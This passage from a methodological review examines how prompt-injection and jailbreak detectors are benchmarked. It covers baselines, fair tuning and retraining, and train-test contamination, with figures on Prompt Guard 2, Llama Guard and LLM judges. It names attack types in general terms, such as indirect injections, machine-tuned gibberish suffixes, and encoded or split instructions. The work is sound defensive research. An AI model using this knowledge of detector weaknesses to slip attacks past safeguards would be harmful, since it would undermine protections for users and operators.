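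A word-count model is a useful baseline because anyone can inspect it. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) examined the word weights of a TF-IDF detector that reads a model's responses. Instructional phrases such as "start by" were associated with high scores, so the detector flagged harmless how-to answers and missed harmful ones written in another style. The same check on a prompt detector would show whether it has learned to recognize attacks or the writing habits of one dataset.

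The transformer classifier matters most when developers have trained a new detector and say that its design is better. Unless they compare it with a standard transformer trained on the same prompts, the entire gain could come from the training data. The transformer is also a strong baseline. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned BERT had the best overall performance on several metrics. For a hybrid detector, the natural baseline is its own transformer without the extra components.

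These baselines are quick to run. Rerunning all the experiments in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, including the transformers, took about 40 minutes on a laptop once the data and models had been downloaded.

### Released guardrails and LLM judges

IBM's guardrail results are now out of date. *TRACE* dates both Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 to 2024, so Llama Guard 2 was already outdated when the IBM paper appeared. Llama Guard 4 followed in 2025. By June 2026, Artificial Analysis was testing Granite Guardian 4.1 and OpenAI's omni-moderation, whereas IBM had tested Granite Guardian 3.0 and OpenAI's text-moderation-007.

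Newer versions of the baselines can overturn a conclusion. In their 2025 evaluation with the BELLS benchmark, Mariaccia and colleagues found that general language models recognised misuse better than specialised detectors. The benchmark's successor, by Waibl and colleagues, includes newer guardrail models and new test data. Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of plain harmful requests with no false alarms, while the best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% with a false alarm rate of 0.3%. The difference in detection was not statistically significant, and the specialised detectors were typically about five times faster.

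LLM judges still did better on jailbreaks. Their median false-positive rate on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks was 14.2%, compared with 50.4% for specialised detectors. But Waibl and colleagues ran each specialised system only on its main task, so the jailbreak results include dedicated detectors such as Lakera Guard and leave out Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 and Granite Guardian. Developers who want to show that their detector beats current guardrail models on jailbreaks will have to run those models themselves.

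One released detector is rarely enough as a baseline. Fomin tested two released DeBERTa classifiers fine-tuned to detect prompt injection. ProtectAI's raised few false alarms but missed most indirect injections, while Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of benign prompts. A paper could report a large gain in detection by comparing its detector only with ProtectAI's, or a large drop in false alarms by comparing it only with Deepset's.

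An LLM judge can be a strong or weak baseline depending on its instruction. Fomin tried four instructions on 10,054 prompts. The judge's detection rate for indirect injections ranged from 11%, at a false-positive rate of 1.4%, to 93%, at a false-positive rate of 18.9%. With the strongest usable instruction, the judge caught 46.0% at a false-positive rate of 3.5%, while Fomin's activation probe caught 68.2% at the same false-positive rate. Testing only one instruction could have produced a very different gap between the judge and the probe.

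The judge model's version also matters, mainly for false alarms. Waibl and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of harmless jailbreak-shaped prompts, while Sonnet 4.5 flagged 25.6%, with nearly the same detection rate. GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2 (12.5% against 15.9%) but caught fewer attacks (86.4% against 90.5%). Evaluators shouldn't assume that the newest model is the strongest baseline on both measures.

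Decision models, such as TypeSafe's Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API, appeared in 2026 as a cheaper alternative to LLM judges. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, describes them as meant to classify quickly and cheaply. Developers have started to compare them with guardrails. For example, Cyril (2026), in *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails*, compares Jev with Red Hat's guardrails. A new detector whose main selling point is low cost should now be compared with at least one decision model. Saha warns that many people leave the threshold at 0.50 without checking it, which would make this baseline look weaker than it is.

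### The protected model's own refusals

A detector adds no protection when it blocks a prompt that the model would have refused anyway. Zizzo and colleagues therefore sent the test prompts straight to Vicuna-13B, an open chat model based on Llama 2, and counted its refusals. Vicuna refused 45.7% of the unseen attacks. Llama Guard 2 flagged 49.7%, only about 15 more prompts. The paper doesn't show how many of the flagged prompts Vicuna also refused, so Llama Guard 2 might have added a lot of protection or very little.

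The way IBM counted refusals makes this baseline less reliable. IBM counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of 13 phrases, including "As an" and "Hello!". A friendly greeting would count, which may explain some of the false alarms behind Vicuna's precision of 0.159. A person or a language model that reads the replies would identify refusals more accurately.

The way IBM generated one group of familiar attacks, known as GCG, also creates a bias in the opposite direction. IBM optimised gibberish against this same Vicuna model and selected versions that worked, so Vicuna's refusal rate on them is necessarily low. Another model might refuse many more of them. Evaluators should therefore use the model that their application runs, and check that nobody tuned the attacks against it.

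### Which baselines a claim needs

No paper needs all eight baselines. Every paper should include the constant answer, at least as a line in the text, because it takes no effort to run. Which of the others to include depends on what the paper claims.

| Claim | Baselines it needs | Baselines it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| The new design is better | Word counts; transformer trained on the same data | Guardrail models, LLM judge, refusals |
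| The detector beats what buyers can get | Several current guardrails or dedicated detectors; LLM judge | Length, keywords, perplexity |
| It matches larger models at lower cost | Word counts; small transformer; current guardrail; LLM judge | Perplexity, refusals |
| It detects machine-tuned gibberish | Perplexity; transformer trained on the same data | Keywords, refusals |
| It makes an application safer | The protected model's refusals; current guardrail | Perplexity, word counts |
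| A new test set is difficult | Length; keywords; word counts; at least one strong detector | Refusals |

Almost any detector can look good if it is compared only with weak baselines. Suppose the new detector were IBM's GPT-2 classifier, which has an F1 of 0.720 on the unseen set. If the only baselines were perplexity, OpenAI Moderation, Vicuna's refusals and Llama Guard 2, the best of them would score 0.474, and GPT-2 would lead by 0.25. Adding DeBERTa, which scores 0.672, would cut the lead to 0.05.

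Published comparisons have this problem in both directions. *GuardNet* (2026) cites two results in favour of lightweight detectors. In one, a random forest on text embeddings scored an F1 of 0.960 and Meta's original Prompt Guard scored 0.303. In the other, a linear model on short runs of characters scored 0.921 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.591. *GuardNet* infers that classical models can surpass transformers in some scenarios. Beating one released transformer doesn't show this, though it may be true. The comparisons lack a transformer fine-tuned on the same prompts as the classical model.

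### Do small classifiers suffice?

Zizzo and colleagues offer two explanations for how well their small classifiers did. One is that public datasets represent jailbreaks well enough, in which case a small classifier can detect them with a fraction of the compute. The other is that larger models generalise better, but public data are too poor to show it.

The unseen sources are a weak test of this, because a new source can contain old attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a dataset of jailbreaks ordered by date, found that some prompts in the JailbreakHub collection resemble ones from JailbreakChat. It compared the first 150 characters of each prompt and removed 18 matching prompts whose dates conflicted. IBM trained on jailbreaks from the research project behind JailbreakHub and used JailbreakChat as an unseen source. IBM removed duplicates but may have missed known templates with a different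 question at the end, so DeBERTa's recall of 0.91 could partly reflect templates it had already learned.

A better test would use types of attack that weren't in the classifier's training data. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* withheld one type of jailbreak at a time from BERT's training data and concluded that performance would probably drop for some types, depending on how closely they resemble the others. This is evidence against relying on a small classifier alone, but it doesn't show that a guardrail model would do better. Outsiders can't withhold attacks from a guardrail model's training data, so they need to test it on attacks that are newer than the model.

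*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guardrail models on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and 33.8% on novel ones. For Granite Guardian 3.2, the gap was only 6.5 points. A detector can be large and built on a language model and still generalise poorly, though the novel prompts may simply have been harder. The comparison also included no small classifier, so the results don't show whether one would have dropped further.

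Harder benign prompts would help too, because a detector with a near-perfect F1 on ordinary test data can still wrongly flag many of them. Shire and Kim's DeBERTa, which had an F1 of 0.988, flagged 31% of 872 benign prompts on security-related subjects from public collections. On the full hard benign set, it flagged 38%, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3 and 15% for Prompt Guard 2. Those lower rates don't make the two Meta models better detectors overall, since both caught fewer than half of the injections in the main test set.

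IBM's data seem too narrow to show that small classifiers suffice, but that doesn't mean larger models are better. To find out, evaluators could choose a cut-off date, train a word-count model and a transformer on attacks posted before it, and compare them with guardrail models released before it. They would test all the models on new kinds of attacks posted after that date and on hard benign prompts, then compare detection rates at the same false-positive rate. If the transformer kept up with the guardrail models, the case for small classifiers would be strong. If it fell behind as the attacks became less familiar, the larger models would have an advantage that IBM's test could not detect. The new test would also need far more than 376 attacks, since only 13 separated DeBERTa from Granite Guardian.

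## Giving every detector equal training, tuning and input

Even a strong baseline can lose for reasons unrelated to its design. Developers often train their own detector on data that resemble the test set and tune it until it works well, but download the baseline and run it once with default settings.

Buyers need to know which released product works best with the weights, threshold and labels its developer supplied. Researchers more often want to know which method learns best from the same data. Comparing a new detector trained on the benchmark's own sources with an off-the-shelf baseline doesn't clearly answer either question. The new detector's score is probably too optimistic for a buyer, whose traffic won't come from those sources. A researcher can't tell whether the new detector won because of its method or its training data.

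### How much retraining changes a baseline

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a paper on prompt injections that wait for a trigger, tested Prompt Guard 2 both as shipped and retrained. It also retrained PIShield, an activation probe with only 4,097 parameters. All the results below use the same 8,002 test examples and a threshold of 0.50. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Detector | Recall | FPR | AUROC |
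|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, as shipped | 13.6% | 0.1% | 0.931 |
| Prompt Guard 2, retrained for one epoch | 87.6% | 0.1% | 0.990 |
| Prompt Guard 2, retrained for three epochs | 92.9% | 4.7% | 0.991 |
| PIShield, retrained | 99.2% | 1.0% | 0.9996 |

If the paper had compared the retrained PIShield only with Prompt Guard 2 as shipped, PIShield would have led by 85.6 points in recall. Against Prompt Guard 2 trained for three epochs, it leads by 6.3 points and raises fewer false alarms. Because both detectors were retrained, this smaller lead reflects the difference between the methods.

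Retraining can also produce a bad baseline. After three epochs, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 47% of benign Wikipedia text. The one-epoch version apparently flagged none of it, and its attack detection rate was only about five percentage points lower. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* attributes the false positives to fine-tuning a whole transformer on this amount of data, but the one-epoch result suggests that training length mattered too. An evaluator who tried only three epochs would have underestimated the baseline.

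A retrained detector's good score may not carry over to other attacks. In *PromptSleuth* (2025), Prompt Guard 2 as shipped missed 177 attacks, and a fine-tuned version missed none on the same dataset. On attacks with the same structure but different content, the fine-tuned version missed 85 of 100.

Papers still often compare a detector trained for the task with one that wasn't. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, trained a text detector with 0.8 billion parameters and compared it with GPT-5.5 as an LLM judge. The trained detector flagged 1.35–7.40% of benign pages, depending on the page format, while GPT-5.5 flagged 19.13–21.21%. This is good evidence that training a small detector for the task helps, but weaker evidence about how the two would compare on pages from other collections, where the small detector would lose any advantage it gained from familiar data.

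Test sets from new sources reduce that advantage. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* used such sets to compare its own trained models with an off-the-shelf LLM Guard. On a set that mixed injections with harmless prompts containing trigger words, LLM Guard caught 0.29% of the attacks and the word-frequency model caught 54.5%, both at a 5% false-positive rate. Familiar sources alone are unlikely to explain that gap.

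### Mirror and Prompt Guard 2

*The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) reports one of the largest gaps between a simple classifier and a released transformer. The classifier is a linear support vector machine, which adds up learned weights for short runs of characters. Corll trained it on 5,000 prompts, grouped by eight types of attack and four languages. Each group pairs attacks with benign prompts of similar format, topic and length, so the classifier can't use those features as shortcuts.

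| Result on 524 test prompts | Linear classifier | Prompt Guard 2, 22M version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, of 248 | 238 (95.97%) | 110 (44.35%) |
| Benign prompts flagged, of 276 | 31 (11.2%) | 14 (5.1%) |
| Precision | 88.5% | 88.7% |
| F1 | 0.921 | 0.591 |

Corll reports the numbers of false alarms, which give false-alarm rates of 31/276 for the linear classifier and 14/276 for the other detector. The linear classifier flags more than twice as many benign prompts, but it also catches more than twice as many attacks, so precision is nearly equal. Some of its lead in recall may therefore come from a looser threshold.

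The test set probably helped the linear classifier too. Corll set the 524 prompts aside before training and checked that none were in the training data, after finding 7% contamination in an early version of the Mirror data. But the test prompts cover the same four languages and eight types of attack as the training prompts, and both sets come from public collections. The linear classifier had therefore trained on similar material, while Prompt Guard 2 was tested against a definition that its developer hadn't built it for.

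According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* documentation, the model should label a prompt malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Corll's attacks also include instructions concealed in documents and attempts to extract hidden information. Some of these may not contain an explicit override, so Prompt Guard 2 could miss them and still work as Meta intended.

Choosing the 22-million-parameter version is also a problem because Meta recommends it for developers who work only with English text, while Corll's test set also contains Russian, Chinese and Arabic. On Meta's multilingual test, the smaller version's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.995 for the 86-million-parameter version. The eight languages in which Meta says it evaluated the two models include English but not Russian, Chinese or Arabic.

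Language probably explains only part of the gap, though. In Corll's published corpus counts, 612 of 2,496 attacks are in Russian, Chinese or Arabic. If the test set has the same mix, about 61 of its 248 attacks are not in English. Prompt Guard 2 missed 138 attacks, so even if it missed all 61 of those, it also missed about 77 of the 187 in English.

Corll gives several reasons for using the smaller version. It is the fastest, which matters for a filter that checks every request, and Corll's own system already runs it as the next layer of defence. Corll also tested the 86-million-parameter version and found nearly identical recall. That would answer the language objection well, but Corll doesn't publish the figures. The claim is plausible because the larger version isn't always better. In one test in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a comparison of prompt-injection detectors, the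 smaller version caught 31.7% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and the larger one caught 10.4%.

The comparison is useful for someone choosing a first filter for Corll's system. It doesn't support the broader conclusion that well-organised data can matter more than model size, because the two detectors differ in both. An earlier experiment by Corll is better evidence because it kept the type of classifier fixed and varied the share of matched training data. Mean F1 was 0.788 without matched data and 0.837 with only matched data, a difference of 0.049. The gap between the linear classifier and Prompt Guard 2 is 0.330. Although the two experiments used different test sets, most of the larger gap is probably due to something other than matched data.

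Corll's comparison lacks a transformer baseline trained on the same 5,000 prompts. When Shire and Kim trained both kinds of classifier on the same data, DeBERTa beat the word-count model by 0.022 in F1. With Corll's data, the linear classifier might still beat the transformer, or its lead might disappear.

Corll also ran both detectors on 2,386 security documents that quote or discuss attacks. The linear classifier flagged 51.9% of them and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%. Raising the linear classifier's threshold cut its rate to 12.3%, but Corll doesn't report how many attacks it would still catch at that setting.

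### An LLM judge's instruction

Evaluators can tune an LLM judge by rewording its instruction. The table gives the full results for Fomin's four versions.

| Instruction | Indirect injections caught | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Classify as safe or unsafe | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Gives the role of "security analyst" | 93.0% | 18.9% |

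Naming the attack more than doubled detection and reduced false alarms, so the judge got better at telling attacks from benign input. The "security analyst" instruction seems mostly to have made the judge more likely to flag any input. With that instruction, it flagged 91.1% of benign emails from one dataset.

Fomin's main comparison uses the plain safe-or-unsafe instruction, which was the weakest of the four instructions on indirect injections. With that instruction, the judge trails the activation probe by 58 points on indirect injections at the same false-positive rate. With three examples added to the instruction, the gap was 22 points on a smaller set of prompts, so most of the 58 points could be due to the instruction.

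Fomin also asked the judge to reason step by step. None of its answers to the adversarial prompts were usable, because the output stopped before the verdict. Fomin calls this a practical limitation of LLM judges, although a higher output limit might have solved it.

An instruction that fails with one model can work with another. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) also told its judges to act as a security analyst, and warned them to avoid false positives on legitimate requests. With that instruction, GPT-4.1-Mini flagged none of the 600 benign text prompts and caught 93% of text jailbreaks. The test prompts and the rest of the instruction differed from Fomin's, so the role may have had little to do with either paper's results.

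Judges of model responses are also sensitive to how their instructions are worded. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 instructions and found that changing only the wording given to the same judge changed the measured share of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points.

Guardrail models that accept a written policy should all receive the same definition of an attack, each in the format its developer recommends. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) did this with Nemotron, Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. It also left Claude 4.5 Sonnet out of some experiments because content filtering made more than 10% of its answers unusable on one benchmark. Evaluators need to decide how to handle such answers before they run the test, because counting a blocked answer as a detection could change the ranking.

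### Baselines left at their default settings

Default thresholds are appropriate for comparing detectors as shipped, provided that the evaluator uses each detector as its developer intended. In *GenTel-Safe*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared their own transformer classifier with seven other detectors. On jailbreaks, Meta's original Prompt Guard had 50.58% accuracy and 96.88% recall.

About half of the test prompts were benign, so accuracy is roughly the average of recall and the share of benign prompts that pass. With accuracy of 50.58% and recall of 96.88%, that share is 2 × 50.58 − 96.88, or about 4%. Prompt Guard therefore flagged about 96% of benign prompts, and a detector that flagged everything would have done almost as well. The published precision implies slightly more attacks than benign prompts and a false-positive rate of about 98%.

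One possible explanation is the choice of label. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* documentation describes three labels: benign, injection and jailbreak. It recommends only the jailbreak label for user prompts. The injection label is meant for web pages and other third-party content, where any instruction is suspicious. Most ordinary user prompts are instructions, so counting both labels as attacks could flag nearly all of them. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues don't specify which labels or threshold they used.

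Their second test fits the same explanation. It combined 1,405 jailbreaks with 9,500 ordinary instructions, and Prompt Guard's accuracy was 20.50%. The precision and recall columns appear to be swapped, because the published accuracies match them only if they are. If so, Prompt Guard caught 91.3% of the jailbreaks and flagged about 90% of the ordinary instructions.

Li and colleagues left Prompt Guard and two other detectors out of a later comparison because all three flagged nearly everything. Trying the jailbreak label alone and a higher threshold would have been better. The original Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.987 on Meta's private English test, so its scores can separate attacks from benign prompts on at least some data.

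Azov and colleagues, who built SALLIE, an activation probe for text and images, handled thresholds more carefully. For most baselines that return a score, they chose the threshold that missed the fewest attacks while flagging no more than 0.1% of benign validation prompts. For JailGuard, which compares a model's responses across altered copies of a prompt, they kept the default thresholds from its original paper.

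At those defaults, JailGuard flagged 8% of benign text prompts and missed 12% of text jailbreaks. SALLIE, using the Phi-3.5 model, flagged 0.5% and missed 39%. The default threshold may have raised JailGuard's detection rate, and these figures don't show which detector is better.

Azov and colleagues' comparison of SALLIE with RCS-KCD, another activation probe, is a good example of equal treatment. They gave both detectors the same models, data splits and threshold rule. They also trained RCS-KCD three times to measure random variation, and reported its results under its own threshold rule as well. With Phi-3.5, RCS-KCD had the higher F1 (0.91 against 0.87), while SALLIE raised far fewer false alarms on text. The tuning wasn't quite equal, because they chose SALLIE's settings from 175 combinations (5 × 5 × 7) for each model and input type, but chose only a layer (from 32 in Phi-3.5) and a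 threshold for RCS-KCD.

The other baselines had a bigger disadvantage. SALLIE and RCS-KCD had access to a training set that included 20,000 prompts from PIShield's dataset. All the benign text prompts and text injections in the test also came from that dataset, although they were different prompts. EEG-Defender, another baseline that uses internal signals, got its reference examples from the validation set instead. Azov and colleagues also fitted PIShield's classifiers on the validation set, at least when choosing which layer to use.

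The validation set contained no text injections, and 14,042 of its 14,292 benign text prompts were exam questions. The 0.1% limit on false alarms did not hold on the test set, where EEG-Defender flagged 77% of benign text prompts and PIShield flagged all of them. The retrained PIShield in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* flagged only 1% of benign examples. The tests differ, but PIShield probably failed here more because of the data it received than because of its design.

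### Long prompts and missing context

Detectors can receive different text even when they run on the same test set. Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens, so if the evaluator keeps only the beginning of a long document, an attack at the end never reaches the detector. The documentation for *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M GEOInjection*, a retrained version, therefore requires users to cut text from the beginning when attacks come at the end.

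Fomin instead splits long text into segments, as Meta recommends, and uses the highest segment score. This keeps the attack in the detector's input, but gives a long benign document more chances to cause a false alarm. If each segment had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a five-segment document would have a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁵). Real segments aren't independent, so the actual figure would differ.

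Length limits also affected the results in Li and colleagues' comparison. Several detectors did worse on jailbreaks when the limit rose from 128 to 256 tokens, and most improved at 384. They suggest that 384 tokens are enough to cover most jailbreak templates, which is odd because they describe their templates as 60 to 100 tokens long. They left two commercial detectors out of this test because users can't change those detectors' limits.

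The context each detector receives also matters. Fomin had to put system instructions inside the first user message for Llama Guard, whose format had no separate place for them. In Azov and colleagues' comparison, the LLM judges received the application's instructions when they were available. When an attack was in an image, text-only detectors saw only the accompanying text, and Azov and colleagues rightly warn that these detectors had less information.

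### A protocol for equal treatment

Evaluators should set a tuning budget before they run any detector, limiting how many labelled prompts they may use and how many configurations they may try for each detector. With a limit of 20 configurations, for example, they could try 20 combinations of learning rate and number of epochs for a transformer, and 20 instructions for an LLM judge. The developer's recommended settings should always be one of the 20.

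Evaluators should make every tuning choice on a common validation set that contains benign prompts from several sources and all the attack types in the test. They should choose the judge's instruction on this set too, because picking the best of several after seeing the test results favours the judge. Retraining can change a detector's scores, so evaluators need to choose the threshold again afterwards. For instance, the retrained GEOInjection model uses a threshold of 0.9808 to keep false positives at or below 2% on its validation data.

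*Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), which studies injections in product documents, shows how to split a small dataset. It tested three off-the-shelf guardrails and trained a guard of its own. It used 30% of the search queries for training, 20% for development and the remaining 50% for testing. Each query was in only one part, so the trained guard couldn't benefit from being tested on a target it had seen in training.

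The paper should record the exact name and revision of each model, and the date of the test if the model runs on a vendor's servers. A parameter count is not enough to identify a model. *Passing the Test You Trained On* lists the "22M" version of Prompt Guard 2 at 71 million parameters in total, because Meta's label counts only the main network. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2* has a useful format, with columns for the dataset revision, threshold, test software and contamination, though it leaves the dataset revisions unspecified. An appendix should give the full policy text or judge instruction, the token limit, and the rule for prompts that exceed it.

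The results should then go into two tables.

| | As shipped | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which product works best today? | Which method learns best from these data? |
| Training data | Chosen by each developer | The same prompts for every detector |
| New detector | The version to be released, tested on sources it did not train on | Trained on the shared prompts |
| Threshold | The developer's default, plus one set on the validation data | Set on the validation data |
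| LLM judge | A fixed instruction with the definition of an attack | Best instruction within the budget, with examples from the shared prompts |
| Closed products | Included | Left out if customers cannot retrain them |

When a developer's main contribution is its training data, giving those data to a baseline is the best way to show their value, though some developers will object that this removes their advantage. If Corll's prompts also improved a transformer more than an equal number of ordinary prompts did, the case for organising data this way would be much stronger.

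Buyers may also need the table of results after retraining. Meta recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard 2 on an application's own prompts, so a company with enough labelled data may never use it as shipped. The table of as-shipped results is more relevant to a company without that data, even if another detector scores much better after retraining.

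## Keeping the test data separate from the training data

Retraining every detector on the same prompts makes a comparison fair only if the test prompts are new to all of them. A detector that has trained on a test prompt, or on a very similar one, can label it correctly without learning anything about attacks in general. Training and test data can overlap in four ways, and a check for one usually misses the others.

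| Overlap | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied prompt | The same text is in both sets | Compare the texts after removing differences in case and spacing |
| Near copy | One text has a changed word or a different suffix | Compare short character sequences or embeddings |
| Shared template | A known role-play script has a new request at the end | Remove the request and compare what remains |
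| Shared dataset style | Two unrelated prompts have the same format, length and subject | Train a classifier to guess which dataset a prompt comes from |

### Copied prompts

While building the Mirror corpus, Corll found that some test prompts were also in the training data. This contamination affected 18.6% of the test prompts for an ordinary baseline corpus and 7% for an early Mirror corpus.

Unequal contamination can create a gap between the scores of equally good detectors. Suppose two detectors each label 80% of new prompts correctly and 100% of the prompts they trained on. If the first trained on 18.6% of the test prompts, it scores 83.7% (0.186 + 0.814 × 0.80). If the second trained on 7% of them, it scores 81.4%. In Corll's case the leak favoured the baseline, so this mistake doesn't always help the new detector.

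Corll compared content hashes before every run to make sure that no copies remained. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and identical texts have identical hashes. A difference in capitalization or spacing changes the hash, so evaluators should first convert everything to lower case and collapse repeated spaces.

*Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, matched texts this way and found 899 of the PL-Guard benchmark's 900 test prompts in the classifier's training data. The classifier's F1 for detecting unsafe text on that benchmark was 0.997, but the paper attributes this score to memorisation and excludes it. For benchmarks with partial overlap, the paper removed the matching prompts and tested on the rest. This is a good solution if evaluators rescore every baseline on the same remaining prompts, because scores from different sets of prompts are not directly comparable.

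### Near copies

Exact matching misses a copy with one changed word. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own detector, looks for near copies by cutting each prompt into overlapping sequences of five characters. It then divides the number of distinct sequences that two prompts share by the number in the two combined. If two prompts have 100 distinct sequences each and share 90, their similarity is 90 / 110, or 0.82. Prompts with a similarity of about 0.8 or above go into the same group. If prompt A resembles B and B resembles C, all three go into one group. Each group stays on one side of the split.

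Goehausen and Sousa train the detector with this grouped split and again with a random split. The difference in F1 estimates how much near copies raised the score. Their headline F1 of 97.4% comes from the random split.

They also shuffle the correct labels and score the detector's existing predictions against the shuffled labels. AUROC falls to 0.51, which they take to confirm that the detector isn't exploiting leaked prompts. But AUROC would fall to about 0.5 even if the detector had memorised the entire test set, because shuffling breaks the link between any predictions and the labels.

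A simpler check is to look for long runs of identical words. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), a paper on guardrails for AI agents, found no run of 10 or 13 words that appeared in both its training and test data. This rules out long verbatim copies, but a copy with every tenth word changed would go undetected.

Oblakov and colleagues checked their guardrail model's training data for both exact and partial matches with test prompts. They found overlap for 21.3% of the test prompts in Aegis-2.0, a content-safety benchmark (about 418 of 1,964). Only 176 of these were substantial verbatim copies, so exact matching alone would probably have missed many. The overlap was 27.1% on a Russian prompt-injection set, because the team had used the same repository as a training source. Their method can't find translated copies or copies disguised by encoding or similar changes,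 so the true figures could be higher.

Embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, can catch some paraphrases. *StepGuard* (2026), which trains guardrails for the individual steps of an agent's work, found the most similar training example for each test instruction. On every benchmark, at least 99.7% of the instructions had a similarity below 0.90. But there is no natural cut-off, because two different questions about explosives may also have very similar embeddings. *StepGuard* therefore trained a version on filtered data to see whether overlapping tool descriptions had raised its scores, and found no systematic drop. Retraining is more informative than a similarity score because it measures how much the overlap changes the results.

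Near copies within a test set cause a different problem. Tehabsim and colleagues found that one released attack collection repeated the same underlying request and varied mainly the machine-tuned suffix, so a detector could catch the whole collection by recognising that request. They rebuilt the collection with 850 different requests and also tested those requests without the suffixes.

### Shared attack templates

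Two prompts can contain different requests and still come from the same template. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) built a dataset from templates and short documents, then trained a transformer classifier on it. With a random split, the classifier's accuracy was 100%, but about 70% of the test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt.

Akhi's second test used new documents and wording, and three types of attack absent from the training data: encoded text, instructions split between variables, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, while a detector that always answered "attack" would have scored 66.0%.

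The detector still caught every attack of the two familiar types in this test, despite the new wording, but only 18.2% of the encoded attacks. The loss in detection therefore came from the unfamiliar attack types. However, the same project had written all the wording. On 60 handwritten injections from Deepset's public dataset, the detector caught only 22.2%.

Adding 24 examples of encoded and split attacks to the training data seemed to solve the problem. Accuracy on a test of those two attack types and benign prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. To check whether the classifier had merely learned the templates of the 24 examples, Akhi then tested it on attacks with different introductory phrases and encodings, and it caught all of them.

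A further test included harmless encoded prompts. The classifier labelled 92.0% of these correctly before the 24 examples, and only 9.3% afterwards. It had apparently learned to treat encoded text itself as an attack. The test set therefore needs benign prompts in the same form as the attacks, as well as separate templates.

Evaluators who generate prompts should record the template for each one and keep all prompts from the same template on the same side of the split. Prompts collected from the internet don't come with this record, so evaluators have to infer which ones share a template. Comparing the first 50 or 150 characters is quick, but it fails when the request comes before the template. Removing the request and grouping the remaining text by similarity is slower but more reliable.

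### Shared dataset style

A classifier can also learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from, even if it has never seen that prompt before. For example, one dataset may consist of office emails, all benign, and another of short questions from a website. The classifier can then label every email correctly from its format alone, but the same rule would mislabel an email that contains an attack.

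Fomin's benchmark shows how much knowing a prompt's source could help a detector. It has 17 datasets after two similar ones are merged. Six are entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so the source determines the label in these 11. The other six contain both labels, but in one, 95.3% of the prompts are malicious. A detector that knew only which dataset each prompt came from and always chose that dataset's more common label would be right on about 94,450 of the 105,034 prompts, or 90%.

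Fomin also trained a classifier to guess which dataset each example came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Guessing at random among the original 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time, and always choosing the largest about 14%. The classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, which converts a language model's internal signals into a long list of features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. With the raw signals instead, accuracy was 89.1%.

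This shows that information about the source is easy to extract, but not that an attack detector relies on it. Showing that requires a test on a source that the detector hasn't trained on.

### Leave-one-dataset-out

Ordinary cross-validation mixes all the datasets together, divides the prompts into, say, five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. Nearly every dataset is therefore in both the training and test data. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) holds out a complete dataset instead:

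1. Remove copies and near copies across datasets, and merge any datasets that were made the same way.
2. Set one dataset aside.
3. Train the detector on all the others, and use only those to choose its settings.
4. Score every prompt in the dataset that was set aside.
5. Start again with a new detector and a different dataset, until each dataset has been the test set once.
6. Report the result for each dataset, then combine them.

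Evaluators can measure only the true-positive rate on an entirely malicious dataset and only the false-positive rate on an entirely benign one. AUROC needs both kinds of prompt, so they have to pool the scores from several rounds to calculate it.

Fomin applied LODO to activation probes, using 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts. Two of the datasets had the same system instruction, so Fomin merged them and ran 17 rounds. For probes on Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.996 under five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 under LODO, so the chance that a random benign prompt scores higher than a random attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

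| Underlying model | Cross-validation AUROC | LODO AUROC | Reported gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The four cross-validation scores are almost identical, so they give no hint that the probes on the two Qwen models generalise much worse. (The last row's gap should be about 16.9 points if both of its AUROCs are correct.)

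Using a dataset's official test split doesn't solve the problem. Six of the datasets have one, and the Llama probe's AUROC on the combined splits was 0.997. The table compares the probe's accuracy on each official split with its accuracy when Fomin held out the whole dataset from training. The two columns use different samples of prompts, so small differences mean little.

| Dataset | Official test split | Whole dataset held out |
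|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
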